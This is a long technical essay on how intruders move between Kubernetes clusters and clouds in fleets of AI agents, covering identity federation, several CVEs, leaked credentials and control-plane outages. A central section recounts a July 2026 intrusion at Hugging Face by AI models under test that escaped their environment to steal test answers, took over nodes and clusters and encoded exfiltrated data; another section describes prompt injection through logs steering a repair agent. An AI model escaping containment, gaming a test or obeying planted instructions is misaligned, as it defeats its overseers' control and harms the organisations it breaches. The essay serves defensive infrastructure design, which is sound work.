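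Those rights can be very wide. Red Hat (2026) reports that its application-manager add-on, which runs on every managed cluster, can perform every action on every type of object. The add-on also acts on objects that tenants create, so an administrator of one namespace could use it to take over the cluster. In the example, the administrator could then reach 150 agents instead of ten, without access to the hub. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72508* recommends a narrower role, which comes with the add-on but is not the default.

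### From a cluster to a cloud

An organisation can store an agent's cloud key in a Secret, in which case anyone who reads the Secret has the key until somebody revokes it. Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a signature check:

1. The cluster has a pair of cryptographic keys. Its API server signs tokens with the private key, and anyone can fetch the public key from a web address that identifies the cluster as the issuer.
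2. A cloud administrator registers that issuer and gives each cloud role a trust policy, which lists the tokens that the role accepts.
3. When the agent's pod starts, the kubelet obtains a short-lived token for the pod's service account from the API server and places it in the pod.
4. The agent's software sends the token to the cloud and asks for a particular role. The cloud checks the signature against the published key, then checks the expiry time, issuer, subject and audience.
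5. If everything matches, the cloud returns a temporary credential for that role.

For the invoice checker, the parts of the token that matter would look like this:

```
issuer:    https://issuer.example.com/aws-cluster-1
subject:   system:serviceaccount:finance:invoice-checker
audience:  sts.amazonaws.com
expires:   one hour after issue
```

The audience is the service a token is meant for, and checking it prevents the token from working at another service. The subject distinguishes the agents within a cluster. In Argo CD's example policy for AWS, the management role accepts only two named service accounts in one namespace. If a policy checked the issuer and audience but not the subject, any pod in the cluster could obtain the role.

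All of this depends on the private key. The cloud can't check whether the invoice checker exists or is running; it can only check a signed text against a public key. Someone who holds the private key can therefore produce a valid token for any service account, with any audience and any expiry time. If k is the key, its reach among cloud roles is

C(k) = { r : the trust policy of role r accepts tokens signed with k },

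which for one member cluster in the example means all 15 roles. RBAC has no effect here, because the API server takes no part in the exchange, and its audit log contains no trace of the forged tokens. Someone who can alter the published keys has the same power, since they can add a key of their own.

An intruder with cluster administrator rights can request tokens for any account from the API server without stealing the key. But a stolen key keeps working after the organisation has removed the intruder and rebuilt every pod, until the clouds stop accepting it.

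A cloud can accept tokens from an issuer outside that cloud. If finance agents in an AWS cluster read invoices from Google Cloud, a Google role has to trust the AWS cluster's issuer, and that cluster's signing key then gives access to roles in both clouds. An intruder with the signing key could move between providers without touching the hub or finding a stored cloud key.

Intruders have already abused federation, though the issuer was GitHub rather than a Kubernetes cluster. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 breach that began when a malicious software package stole a developer's GitHub token. Within three days, the intruders used GitHub's existing trust relationship with AWS to get temporary credentials for a deployment role. As far as the report shows, the AWS checks worked as designed. But the role could create other roles, so the intruders gave themselves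 full administrator rights, copied data and shut down production servers and databases. They could not have gained administrator rights this way if the role had only been able to update existing deployments.

The mid-2025 intrusion at the cryptocurrency exchange, in which attackers used a stolen deployment token to gain broad access to the production cluster, also spread to the cloud. According to Unit 42, the attackers got into the developer's workstation through a phishing message and later used the token to leave a backdoor in a production pod. They then moved into the exchange's cloud-hosted backend, collected more credentials and reached the financial systems. Unit 42 doesn't specify which credential let them move from the cluster to the cloud. The cluster stage of the attack would have been much harder if the deployment account had no access to secrets or other namespaces.

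Google Cloud describes a similar theft from a cryptocurrency organisation in 2025, though neither account makes clear whether the victim was the same. In Google's account, the intruders edited the deployment settings so that every new pod would download a backdoor as it started. The controllers that normally repair an application therefore reinstalled the backdoor whenever they created a pod. The intruders then used a database password from one pod's settings to take over several customer accounts and withdraw several million dollars.

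On 10 May 2026, Sysdig saw an AI agent go from a marimo notebook to a copy of an internal database in under an hour. On the way, the agent made 12 cloud API calls in 22 seconds from 11 network addresses, which defeated detection methods that check each address separately.

### From a shared repository or registry to every cluster

Mandatory review by a second person makes it harder for an intruder to reach all 900 agents through the shared Git repository. An intruder could also attack clusters through an image registry, because a node runs whatever image the registry returns for a given name. Names often end in a tag, a label that the image's owner can move to a different image. An intruder with write access to the registry can put different code behind the same tag, and pods start running it after their nodes next fetch the image. This substitution fails if the files identify the image by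 its digest, a fingerprint of the contents. If all 900 agents use one image by tag, the intruder can reach all of them through the registry without leaving a suspicious change in Git.

Repositories and registries can also leak credentials, and in that case the trace starts from the public internet. In autumn 2025, GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, searched public GitHub repositories and Docker Hub, a public image registry, for Kubernetes credentials and tested the matches. The working credentials gave access to 44 active clusters. Only four had more than ten nodes, though one had over 200. About 30% had been exposed for more than two years. The test didn't establish whether attackers had entered any of them.

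In one case GitGuardian reported, a token in a public image gave access to a cluster whose Secrets contained registry credentials, and these opened private images and private GitHub organisations. GitGuardian doesn't say whether the credentials allowed changes. If they did, and other clusters took their configuration from a repository in one of those organisations, the token for one cluster would have given an attacker a way into all of them.

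Credentials for GitHub's image registry make this more likely, because the same personal access token can also work for GitHub itself. GitGuardian matched 2,034 registry credentials to a host and found that 46% of them were still valid, and the scan led to 730 private GitHub repositories. A cluster only has to download images, so its registry credential doesn't need permission to write images or read source code.

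Intruders also attack the automation that builds software from repositories. McDaniel (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained*, reports that a campaign called GhostAction targeted 2,577 secrets across 772 repositories. If one of those secrets is a cluster login, the map needs an arrow from the build system to that cluster.

### From a member to the hub, or to other members

Traffic between a hub and its members runs both ways. The hub needs status reports from each member, and a member that fetches its own instructions needs a login on the hub. The design is safe only if that login can only read the member's own instructions and report its own status.

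Karmada, an open-source hub for managing clusters in several clouds, broke this rule before version 1.12.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-56513 Detail*, clusters registered in pull mode, where they fetch their instructions from the hub, had excessive rights on it. Anyone with such a cluster's credentials could become administrator of the whole federation, which in the example would let an intruder reach 900 agents instead of 150. Version 1.12.0 fixed this by restricting the rights attached to those credentials.

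A member cluster may also be able to attack its peers while the hub stays intact. Submariner joins clusters through encrypted tunnels. Each cluster posts its network details to a shared namespace called the broker, and the others read them to set up their ends of the tunnels. Red Hat's *Bug 2507524 (CVE-2026-66780)* (2026) records that the token given to every member let it rewrite any other member's entry. An intruder in one cluster could therefore redirect tunnels between other clusters through a machine the intruder controlled and intercept the traffic.

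An AI-assisted code audit found the flaw, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-66780* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of 25 November 2026. Its severity is unclear. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-66780* (2026) shows that the score fell from 9.9 to 6.5 on 1 September, when the record's title changed to a different problem, a token that appears in log files. The description still concerns the broker role, so the lower score may not apply to that role. OffSeq lists a fix in version 2.17.1 of Red Hat's product, but an administrator should still check after updating whether the role's permissions have shrunk.

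Intercepting traffic does not give the intruder control of more agents unless the traffic contains credentials or instructions that no other encryption protects. Narrowing the broker role might not be enough. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66785* (2026) describes a related flaw in which a member claims network ranges that belong to others, and an intruder could presumably do that within the member's own entry.

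Two more Submariner flaws extend the trace, one at its start and one at its end. NVD's *CVE-2026-66782 Detail* describes a long-lived broker token inside an ordinary Kubernetes object, so an intruder who can read that object doesn't need to control the member cluster. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66786* (2026) describes how a malicious member could run code with full rights on another cluster's gateway node if the tunnels use certificates to authenticate. From there the intruder might use the tokens of other pods on the node to take over the second cluster, then repeat this in the remaining four. That would bring the count to 900 without control of the hub. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:63016* (2026) lists all four Submariner flaws in one advisory, so they belong in the same round of updates.

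### Agents that administer clusters

An agent that repairs failing programs, like the one in Ramhit's example, has to read logs, tickets and error messages. Language models cannot reliably tell information from instructions in such text. Every source of text therefore needs an arrow to the agent, marked as applying only if the model follows instructions in that text.

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with a hidden instruction. The invoice checker fails on the file and writes the instruction to its log. A repair agent on the hub reads the log and follows the instruction. It uses its own valid credential, RBAC permits the change, and the change looks like routine repair work in the audit log. The supplier has no account in the organisation, but can reach 900 agents if the repair agent may change every cluster, or ten if it may only edit `finance` in one cluster. If the repair agent can only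 propose changes, the result depends on the people who review them.

A hidden instruction can succeed even if the model rarely follows it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In the marimo intrusion of 29 May, the attacker's own software followed planted text. An error message mentioned another address, and the software promptly sent a request there. Clark regards this as evidence that a language model was running the attack, because a person would have ignored the line. A simple program that follows every address it finds might have done the same, though Clark also describes commands that changed in response to earlier results. The planted text suggests that the notebook was probably a decoy. The incident shows that the problem also occurs outside laboratory demonstrations,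 but a single harmless request doesn't show how often someone could steer an agent that administers clusters.

Malicious code can also give an agent instructions directly. In the GitHub-to-AWS breach, the package that stole the developer's token also prompted the AI tool on the developer's computer to search for configuration files. Because the package was already running there, it could use the tool as the developer would, without hiding the request in a document.

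### Which boundaries the intruders crossed

The cases differ in how far the intruders are known to have got.

| Case | Another cluster | A cloud beyond the cluster | A second cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange intrusion, mid-2025 (Unit 42) | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Cryptocurrency theft, 2025 (Google Cloud) | None reported | Yes, a cloud database | None reported |
| GitHub-to-AWS breach, 2025 (Google Cloud) | No Kubernetes cluster reported | Yes, starting from GitHub | None reported |
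| React2Shell attacks, December 2025 (Unit 42) | None reported | Yes, in several cases | None reported |
| marimo intrusion, 29 May 2026 (Clark) | None reported | Stole AWS keys; no use reported | None reported |
| Leaked credentials, autumn 2025 (GitGuardian) | 44 clusters, with no reported movement between them | Registries and GitHub | None reported |
| CVE-2026-66780 in Submariner (Red Hat) | Possible; no known use | Not part of the flaw | Possible if the tunnels join clusters in different clouds |

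None of these accounts describes an intruder moving from one cluster to another, or from one cloud provider to another. Unit 42 describes VoidLink, a malware framework with components for stealing Kubernetes tokens and moving across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but it reports no attack in which VoidLink moved between clouds.

Published cases are a small and uneven sample, and victims rarely disclose how many clusters they run. Some intruders may also have had no reason to go further. At the cryptocurrency exchange, a single production cluster gave access to the financial systems, so the intruders could steal millions without looking for a hub.

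## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a worked case

In July 2026 an intruder crossed from one cluster into others at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is unusually frank about the company's configuration mistakes.

The intruders were AI models, including an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. During the test, they got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. No person directed the individual steps of the intrusion. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions from its servers.

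Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July. The 6,280 "clusters" in some reports are groups of these actions, not Kubernetes clusters. According to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder spent about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, on Saturday 11 July.

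*Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-management software, counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the three phases that reached internal systems.

### From one pod to a whole cluster

Hugging Face processes user-uploaded datasets in pods on a production cluster. The intruder got in through two flaws in the processing software. One let it read files in a pod, including settings that contained AWS keys and a database password, and the other let it run its own code there.

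From inside the pod, that code could contact the cloud's metadata service, which gives a machine its settings and temporary credentials for its cloud role. Nothing stopped a pod from requesting the node's credentials, so the intruder obtained them. The cluster ran on AWS's hosted Kubernetes, which lets anyone holding those credentials log in to the cluster as the node.

Nodes can request service account tokens because the kubelet has to supply them to pods. The intruder used the node's identity to request 24-hour tokens for a storage driver, a program that connects pods to disks. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission policy rejected pods with full access to their node. By 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the intruder had used this permission to become administrator of one node. The intruder then spread to eleven nodes using programs that restarted themselves,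 so deleting the pods would not have removed the intruder.

Between 20:23 and 21:32 the intruder read the cluster's Secrets, one of which contained 136 keys. Hugging Face traces everything that followed to that Secret. Encrypting the database would not have helped, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI models and reviewed by a person. The intruder read the Secrets through the API server, which decrypts them for anyone RBAC allows to read them.

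### One identity for several clusters

One of the 136 keys was the login of a broker, an internal service that relayed connections to several clusters. Those clusters all accepted the same identity from the broker, and Hugging Face had put that identity in `system:masters`, the group that bypasses RBAC. Delinea quotes the company as describing the stolen credential as "cluster-admin everywhere".

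The intruder used this login at 22:43. A single request to the broker returned the addresses and certificates of every cluster it served, and the intruder then had administrator rights on two clusters within one second. Both trackr.live and Delinea give the one-second figure, which trackr.live attributes to Hugging Face. Both rely on the company's timeline, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figure.

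Delinea adds that the intruder reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared identity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had mentioned only "several internal clusters".

SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a threat-intelligence team recovered 510 files that the intruder had stored in two public repositories. The files were uploaded between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning. These times cover less than nine hours of the campaign, but they are some outside evidence for Hugging Face's account of when the intruder gained wider access.

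The speed of the last step matters less than it sounds. As trackr.live observes, a person with the same login would have reached the same clusters by lunchtime. The intruder moved from the first of those clusters to the second too quickly for anyone to step in, but it had taken over a node nearly three hours earlier.

The broker was in effect a hub, although it relayed connections rather than deploying software. It would belong beside the hub administrator in the inventory, but an auditor who listed only deployment tools and GitOps repositories would have missed it.

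### Why the shared identity mattered more than the first flaw

The first flaw exposed one pod. If Hugging Face had fixed it earlier, this attempt would have failed at that point, but the intruder tried thousands of actions and kept returning to earlier leads. Any other flaw that exposed the same Secrets would have given the intruder the same administrator rights on other clusters.

Suppose that each of the six member clusters in the 900-agent fleet has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its Secrets, and that each stores a copy of the same administrator login. A break-in at any cluster then gives access to all 900 agents. The chance of at least one break-in is about 5.9% a year, so the expected loss is 0.059 × 900 ≈ 53 agents a year. At the same odds, the expected loss was 9 agents both with separate logins and with a single central credential, so copying one login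 into every cluster is worse than keeping it in one place. Each copy gives an intruder another chance to steal the login, and the security of the whole fleet may depend on its least protected cluster.

It is unclear whether every cluster at Hugging Face stored the broker's login. One production cluster did, and that was enough.

Analysts of the incident identify different weak points. Delinea considers blocking access to the metadata service the most valuable single fix, because that access let the intruder go from controlling a pod to controlling its node, and blocking it takes only a configuration change. This would have closed the route the intruder took, but it would have left the AWS keys and database password in the pod. trackr.live also notes that pods sharing their node's network can often still reach the service after an administrator restricts it. Blocking metadata access would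 have made the first cluster harder to capture, but the shared identity determined how many other clusters the intruder could enter afterwards.

### What separate, narrow credentials would have changed

Hugging Face's broker login worked in several clusters and had unlimited rights in each. An organisation can correct either fault without correcting the other. The table applies the four combinations to the 900-agent fleet. "Narrow" means the login can only read pod status.

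| Broker login | Agents at risk if the intruder has only the login | Agents at risk if the intruder already controls the cluster where it found the login |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, administrator | 900 | 900 |
| Shared, narrow | 0 | 150 |
| Separate for each cluster, administrator | 150 | 150 |
| Separate for each cluster, narrow | 0 | 150 |

At Hugging Face the intruder already controlled nodes in the first cluster and could read its Secrets, so the right-hand column is the closer match. Either correction would probably have stopped the intruder from gaining administrator rights on other clusters by this route. A separate login would have worked only on the cluster the intruder was already in, and a narrow one would have let it view the other clusters but not change them.

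A real broker may need more than read access, for example to restart a program. A shared login would then put some agents in every cluster at risk. Using a separate login for each cluster limits the damage to one cluster.

They work only if each cluster stores its own login and no others. If Hugging Face had created a login for every cluster and put them all in the object with 136 keys, the intruder would have obtained them together. The broker also has to get its logins from somewhere, so an intruder who captured it might still be able to use them all. The broker would still have disclosed its list of clusters to anyone who could query it, although addresses and certificates alone are not enough to log in.

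Several routes in the incident did not depend on the broker at all:

| Route | What it gave the intruder | How far the intruder got |
|---|---|---|
| Storage driver's permission to create pods | Control of nodes in the first cluster | Eleven nodes |
| Database password in the pod's settings | An internal database | Read it; Hugging Face found no changes and no bulk copying |
| Key for the company's private network | Access to internal build and test systems | Enrolled its own devices 181 times |
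| Key for signing identity tokens | Valid tokens on demand | Delinea reports only reads of the intruder's own private datasets |
| Credential for a GitHub application | Write access to a small number of internal repositories | Opened a pull request; no change reached production |

The private network ran on software from Tailscale, which says that the intruder exploited no flaw in its product. The key was reusable and existed to enrol machines for automated testing, so the network accepted the intruder's devices as test machines. (noze treats the 181 enrolments as 181 devices that the intruder reached, but Tailscale describes them as nodes that it added.)

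The signing key could have been used to do more damage than its observed use suggests, because its holder can forge tokens without leaving a record at the issuer. According to trackr.live, a service can still reject a correctly signed token because of its expiry time, intended audience or permissions. Separate broker logins would not have affected any of this.

Designers of an agent fleet should examine the repository route most closely. At Hugging Face, a policy on what the build system may execute stopped the intruder's attempt to interfere with that system. In the example fleet, a stolen credential that could merge changes to the shared Git repository would put 900 agents at risk, even if the broker had six separate logins with narrow permissions.

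### Where narrow permissions held

The same intrusion provides some evidence that narrow permissions work. According to Delinea, the node's cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. The intruder had sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether a change would be allowed without making it, so the refusals show what the role's permissions excluded but not whether those limits would have withstood a determined attack. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The main database for its public site accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the intruder could not reach it.

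These limits took effect even though no one had noticed the attack. They help explain why an intruder with administrator rights on several clusters did not gain the same rights over the cloud account.

### The alert that did not reach anyone

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Tools that watch running programs and collect security logs produced signals, and an AI-based system correlated them and correctly identified an attack. But the system did not rate the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team. Hugging Face says it lost "precious time in the response" as a result. noze reports that the signals were not correlated, which contradicts the company's account.

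The delay mattered because the intruder took over a node at 19:53 but didn't use the broker to cross into other clusters until 22:43. An alert that reached an engineer soon after the takeover would have left up to two hours and 50 minutes to cut off the node or revoke the broker's login. Delinea doesn't say when the system recognised the attack, so it is unclear how much of that time a working alert would have left. The last recovered action came on Monday at 14:14 UTC, more than 39 hours after the intruder used the broker.

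During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The intruder had also encoded the data it sent out. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets in that traffic, and that the investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Rotating only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

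### The repairs

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened its admission rules. It had also changed its alerting so that a serious alert would page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Delinea lists further repairs from the July timeline. Hugging Face blocked all pods from the metadata service and moved more programs to workload identity, which reduces the number of stored keys. It replaced its infrastructure credentials, including those on clusters the intruder had never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution.

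The company shut down the broker and began to rebuild it. Giving the broker a separate login for each cluster, with only the rights it needs there, would correct the original mistake, but Delinea's list does not include how the new broker will log in.

Credentials may need replacing even on clusters that seem untouched. Delinea argues that when systems share long-lived credentials, a company cannot prove what an intruder did not reach. An intruder can also copy a credential and use it later, so a cluster's keys may have been stolen even if there has been no suspicious activity on it.

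Separate broker logins would have made some of this work unnecessary, but probably not all of it, because the intruder had also taken the network key and the signing key. Replacing a signing key may not block forged tokens immediately. According to trackr.live, services often cache the public key they use to check tokens, so a forged token can work until it expires or the service discards the old key.

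### How far the case applies to a fleet of agents

The AI models in this incident were the attackers. The published accounts describe them taking over pods, nodes and clusters, but not rewriting an agent's prompt or changing its tools. Anyone with administrator access to those clusters could have done that to any agent deployed there, but this is an inference from how Kubernetes works, not something observed at Hugging Face.

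The harm to customers was small compared with the access the intruder gained. Hugging Face reported that the intruder read five customer datasets and some records of search queries. The extracts on skybrian-links say the datasets contained solutions to the test, but the wording quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says only that their names and files suggest a connection. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages. The harm may have been limited partly because the intruder was looking for test answers. Someone with the same administrator rights who wanted money or lasting control would have had different targets.

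The case is also one company's experience, and that company is the main source for it. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but noze still lists independent confirmation of the findings as an open question.

The case doesn't show an intruder crossing from one cloud provider to another through an orchestrator. The cloud mechanisms that trackr.live describes all belong to AWS. The models ran the campaign from an environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* that Modal's own infrastructure remained intact. The models entered Hugging Face from there through a dataset upload, not through a credential that linked the two companies' clusters. If clusters in several clouds accepted one administrator login, the same theft could in principle open all of them, but Hugging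 Face's published account doesn't show that happening.

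## Keeping agents running when the control plane is down

The intruder at Hugging Face used the control planes to spread, so it needed them to keep working. But a control plane can also stop responding, for example after a faulty update, and then the people responsible for the agents can't use it.

If the hub fails, each member cluster's own control plane still replaces failed pods, and only changes that come through the hub have to wait. Losing a member cluster's API server does more damage to the 150 agents in that cluster.

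### What continues and what stops

According to *Troubleshooting Clusters*, Unofficial Kubernetes' copy of older project documentation, existing pods keep working when the control plane is down unless they depend on the Kubernetes API, but nobody can start, update or stop a pod. This means that an agent already doing harm can't be shut down in the usual way.

| Function | While the API server is unreachable |
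|---|---|
| Agent that is already running | Continues, if it can still find its model and tools and log in to them |
| Crashed container | The kubelet can restart it on the same node |
| Failed node | Its agents stay down, because nothing places them elsewhere |
| Scaling up, or deploying a new agent | Stops |
| Changes to prompts, tools or approval lists | Stop, including GitOps corrections |
| Identity tokens | Work until they expire, but the kubelet can't renew them |

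If the control plane went down, the invoice checker would keep reading invoices and calling its model with the key it already has. An agent that repairs programs in the cluster would have more difficulty because it uses the Kubernetes API directly. According to Prometheus Operator's *Kube API Down*, a guide for on-call engineers, services that do this start to behave erratically.

### Why agents can be more exposed than ordinary services

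A web service's pods are already running when a new user arrives, so serving that user doesn't require the control plane. But when an agent runs code in a fresh sandbox for each session, every new session begins with a SandboxClaim, which the API server has to store and a controller has to act on. During a control plane outage, existing sessions continue, but every new session fails.

Starting sandboxes in advance makes sessions begin faster, but does little to help when the control plane is down. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that a pool on Google's hosted Kubernetes can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. But Agent Sandbox still writes to the API server to assign a sandbox from the pool, so when that server is down, no one can claim one, even if the pool is full of running sandboxes.

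A pool can help if the application claims sandboxes ahead of time and hands them out itself. With 200 claimed sandboxes and ten new sessions a minute, it could serve new users for 20 minutes. It would then run out, because refilling the pool also requires the API server. *The warm sandbox pool* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that owners have to size the pool by guessing at traffic they don't control. If a burst of users empties the pool in normal times, later users wait for a slow start, but during an outage they can't get a sandbox at all.

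When the API server is overloaded but still running, administrators can reserve some of its capacity for sandbox claims. Agent Sandbox supplies settings that do this and keep bulk refilling of the pool from delaying urgent claims, but the default installation doesn't apply them.

Suspending idle agents creates the same dependence. An interactive agent can be idle for up to 95% of a session (Ibryam, 2026, *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents*), so shutting down its pod while it waits saves money. If all 150 agents in a cluster were idle that much and always suspended when idle, only seven or eight would be running at the start of an outage. In Agent Sandbox, the controller handles pausing and resuming (*Overview*), so the other agents couldn't resume during the outage.

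Agent Substrate, the newer layer that kagent can use, keeps a small set of worker pods running and moves agents on and off them. A demonstration in the project's description, Agent Substrate (2026), runs about 250 sessions on eight pods. According to kagent's *Code Share*, resuming an agent bypasses the Kubernetes scheduler, and the agents' records are stored in a separate database, Valkey or Redis. Agents could presumably still be resumed during a Kubernetes outage as long as the worker pods survived.

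But Substrate has its own control plane, which CNCF's *Why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026) describes as managing the agents. An outage there would stop agents from resuming even if Kubernetes were healthy. In May 2026, the project's description warned that Substrate was not ready for production, though Fussell notes that Google has since made it available on its hosted Kubernetes.

### How long the tokens last

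An agent that avoids all of these problems can still lose access to its cloud. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet asks the API server for a new identity token when the old one has used up 80% of its life or is more than 24 hours old. For a token valid for 60 minutes, renewal falls at minute 48. The worst time for an outage to begin is just before that:

```
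minute 0     API server issues the token
minute 47    API server becomes unreachable
minute 48    kubelet tries to renew the token and fails
minute 59    agent exchanges the token for a cloud session
minute 60    token expires
minute 119   cloud session expires
```

The token expires 13 minutes into the outage. Until then, the agent can still exchange it for a cloud session, because the cloud doesn't check the token with the API server. The exchange fails if the cloud needs to fetch the cluster's public key and only the API server publishes it, so it is safer to publish a copy elsewhere. If the agent exchanges the token 12 minutes into the outage and the session lasts 60 minutes, it keeps its cloud access until 72 minutes after the outage began. Any cloud session it already had would also last for its full term.

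If the outage had begun at minute 49, the agent would have had a new token with 59 minutes left. In general, a token with lifetime T has at least 0.2T left when an outage starts, provided T is no more than 30 hours. With 60-minute tokens, no agent loses its token in the first 12 minutes. If the agents started at random times, the share whose tokens have expired after t minutes is

(t − 12) / 48, for t between 12 and 60.

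After half an hour that is 37.5%, or about 56 of the cluster's 150 agents. All tokens have expired after an hour.

*Managing Service Accounts* gives one hour as the default token lifetime, but the real lifetime can be much longer. Kubernetes requests 3,607 seconds for a pod's ordinary token, yet the sample token in the Kubernetes instructions expires 365 days after issue and only triggers a warning after 3,607 seconds. Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* links the longer validity to a smooth transition for older software. The sample token is for the API server itself. A token for an outside service can have a lifetime set in the pod's file, such as two hours in one example, so an administrator should check the expiry time in the actual tokens.

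### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new monitoring service installed in all the company's clusters. The service caused every node to send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. OpenAI had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and noticed nothing wrong. If the work per request is proportional to the number of nodes n, the total load grows with n², so a test cluster a tenth of the size would have only a hundredth of the load.

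The control planes of most large clusters failed. Programs that were already running should have carried on, but they used DNS to find each other, and DNS in these clusters depended on the API servers. Each node had cached earlier DNS answers, which expired over about 20 minutes. The change took 29 minutes to install, from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, so the caches hid much of the damage while the change was still spreading. Once the caches were empty, the extra lookups put even more load on the control planes.

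OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute customers were first affected. They needed to delete the monitoring service, but the API servers were too overloaded to process the request. The engineers worked in parallel to shrink clusters, block network access to the administrative interface and add API server capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38.

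OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters, but the same change reached all of them within half an hour. The example fleet has the same weakness because its six clusters follow one Git repository. If the fleet's name lookup also depended on the API servers, the invoice checker would lose contact with `finance-tools` when those servers failed, even though both programs were still running.

Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, thinks a couple of lines of configuration could have made the incident much less severe. He works for Render, a hosting company that runs its own Kubernetes clusters, and assumed that OpenAI's setup resembled Render's.

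The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. APIStatus.watch's *OVHcloud outage on Oct 13, 2026* (2026) reproduces a notice from OVHcloud, a French hosting company, whose Kubernetes API servers in one location were unstable for 20 minutes. The notice doesn't mention any AI service. By the formula above, a complete outage of that length would have left about 25 of 150 agents with expired tokens, but access was only intermittent, so many renewals probably succeeded.

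Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption at leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, based on user reports to the site Downdetector (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). AI services therefore fail often enough to plan for, but user reports don't show whether a control plane failed or a login page broke.

### Making running work independent of the control plane

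OpenAI's outage shows that work already in progress should not need the control plane. An agent should keep a local copy of its prompt, model address and tool addresses, and use the last known values when it can't fetch new ones. Name lookup should do the same. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — locked out of the control plane* explains in its lesson on the OpenAI case that a cache that discards its answers when they expire only postpones the failure.

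New versions should roll out to one cluster at a time, with a wait between clusters longer than the lifetime of any cache the change could affect. OpenAI's caches lasted 20 minutes, so a 30-minute wait would probably have exposed the fault while few clusters had the new service. In the example fleet, updating all six clusters would take two and a half hours because of the five waits between them.

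Tokens also act as a cache, so agents with 60-minute tokens can look healthy for up to an hour after an update breaks token renewal. The wait between rollout stages therefore has to be longer than an hour, which makes the whole rollout take more than five hours. That is acceptable for a monitoring tool but slow for an urgent security fix, which may justify taking more risk. A fault that appears only in large clusters will also stay hidden until the change reaches one, however long the waits are, so engineers need to test the load on an API server at full size.

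Engineers also need a way to reach the API server that doesn't compete with ordinary traffic. OpenAI had no such mechanism in 2024 and promised to build one. The emergency route shouldn't depend on the cluster's DNS, the hub or a login service running in the same cluster. It should also be listed in the inventory of authority, because its credential will usually have administrator rights.

Regular tests can show whether these measures keep agents running. OpenAI planned to test how long its services could survive without a control plane. A team running agents could cut off a test cluster's API server for two hours, long enough for 60-minute tokens and the cloud sessions obtained with them to expire. The test would also show which agents can't start a session.

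### The conflict with revocation

An agent that can work through a long outage can also keep working after someone tries to revoke its access. Suppose the API server is healthy, and an engineer learns at minute 47 that an intruder has copied the invoice checker's token. The engineer deletes the pod, and the API server stops accepting the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, which is usually the time of the delete request plus a short grace period.

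The cloud doesn't check whether the pod still exists, so it accepts the copied token until minute 60. A session that the intruder opens at minute 59 lasts until minute 119, unless someone blocks access in the cloud itself. The intruder can therefore use the same 72 minutes of access that would have kept the agent running during an outage.

A longer token lifetime lets agents keep working through a longer outage, but it also gives an intruder more time to use a stolen token. OpenAI's outage lasted four hours and 22 minutes. To guarantee that no token expires in that time, 20% of the token's lifetime has to be at least 262 minutes, which requires a lifetime of nearly 22 hours. An intruder who copied a new token could then use it for most of a day.

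Intruders might also cause an outage on purpose. If a tool accepts an agent's last known permissions whenever it can't reach the control plane, an intruder can delay the removal of those permissions by overloading the API server.

How long an agent should continue on cached credentials depends on the harm it could do. A rough comparison is possible if harm builds up steadily. Let a be the expected hours of outage per year and c the cost of each hour without the agent. Let p be the yearly chance that someone steals its credential, e the extra hours for which a longer lifetime would leave it usable, and d the damage per hour. The longer lifetime is worthwhile if

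a × c > p × e × d.

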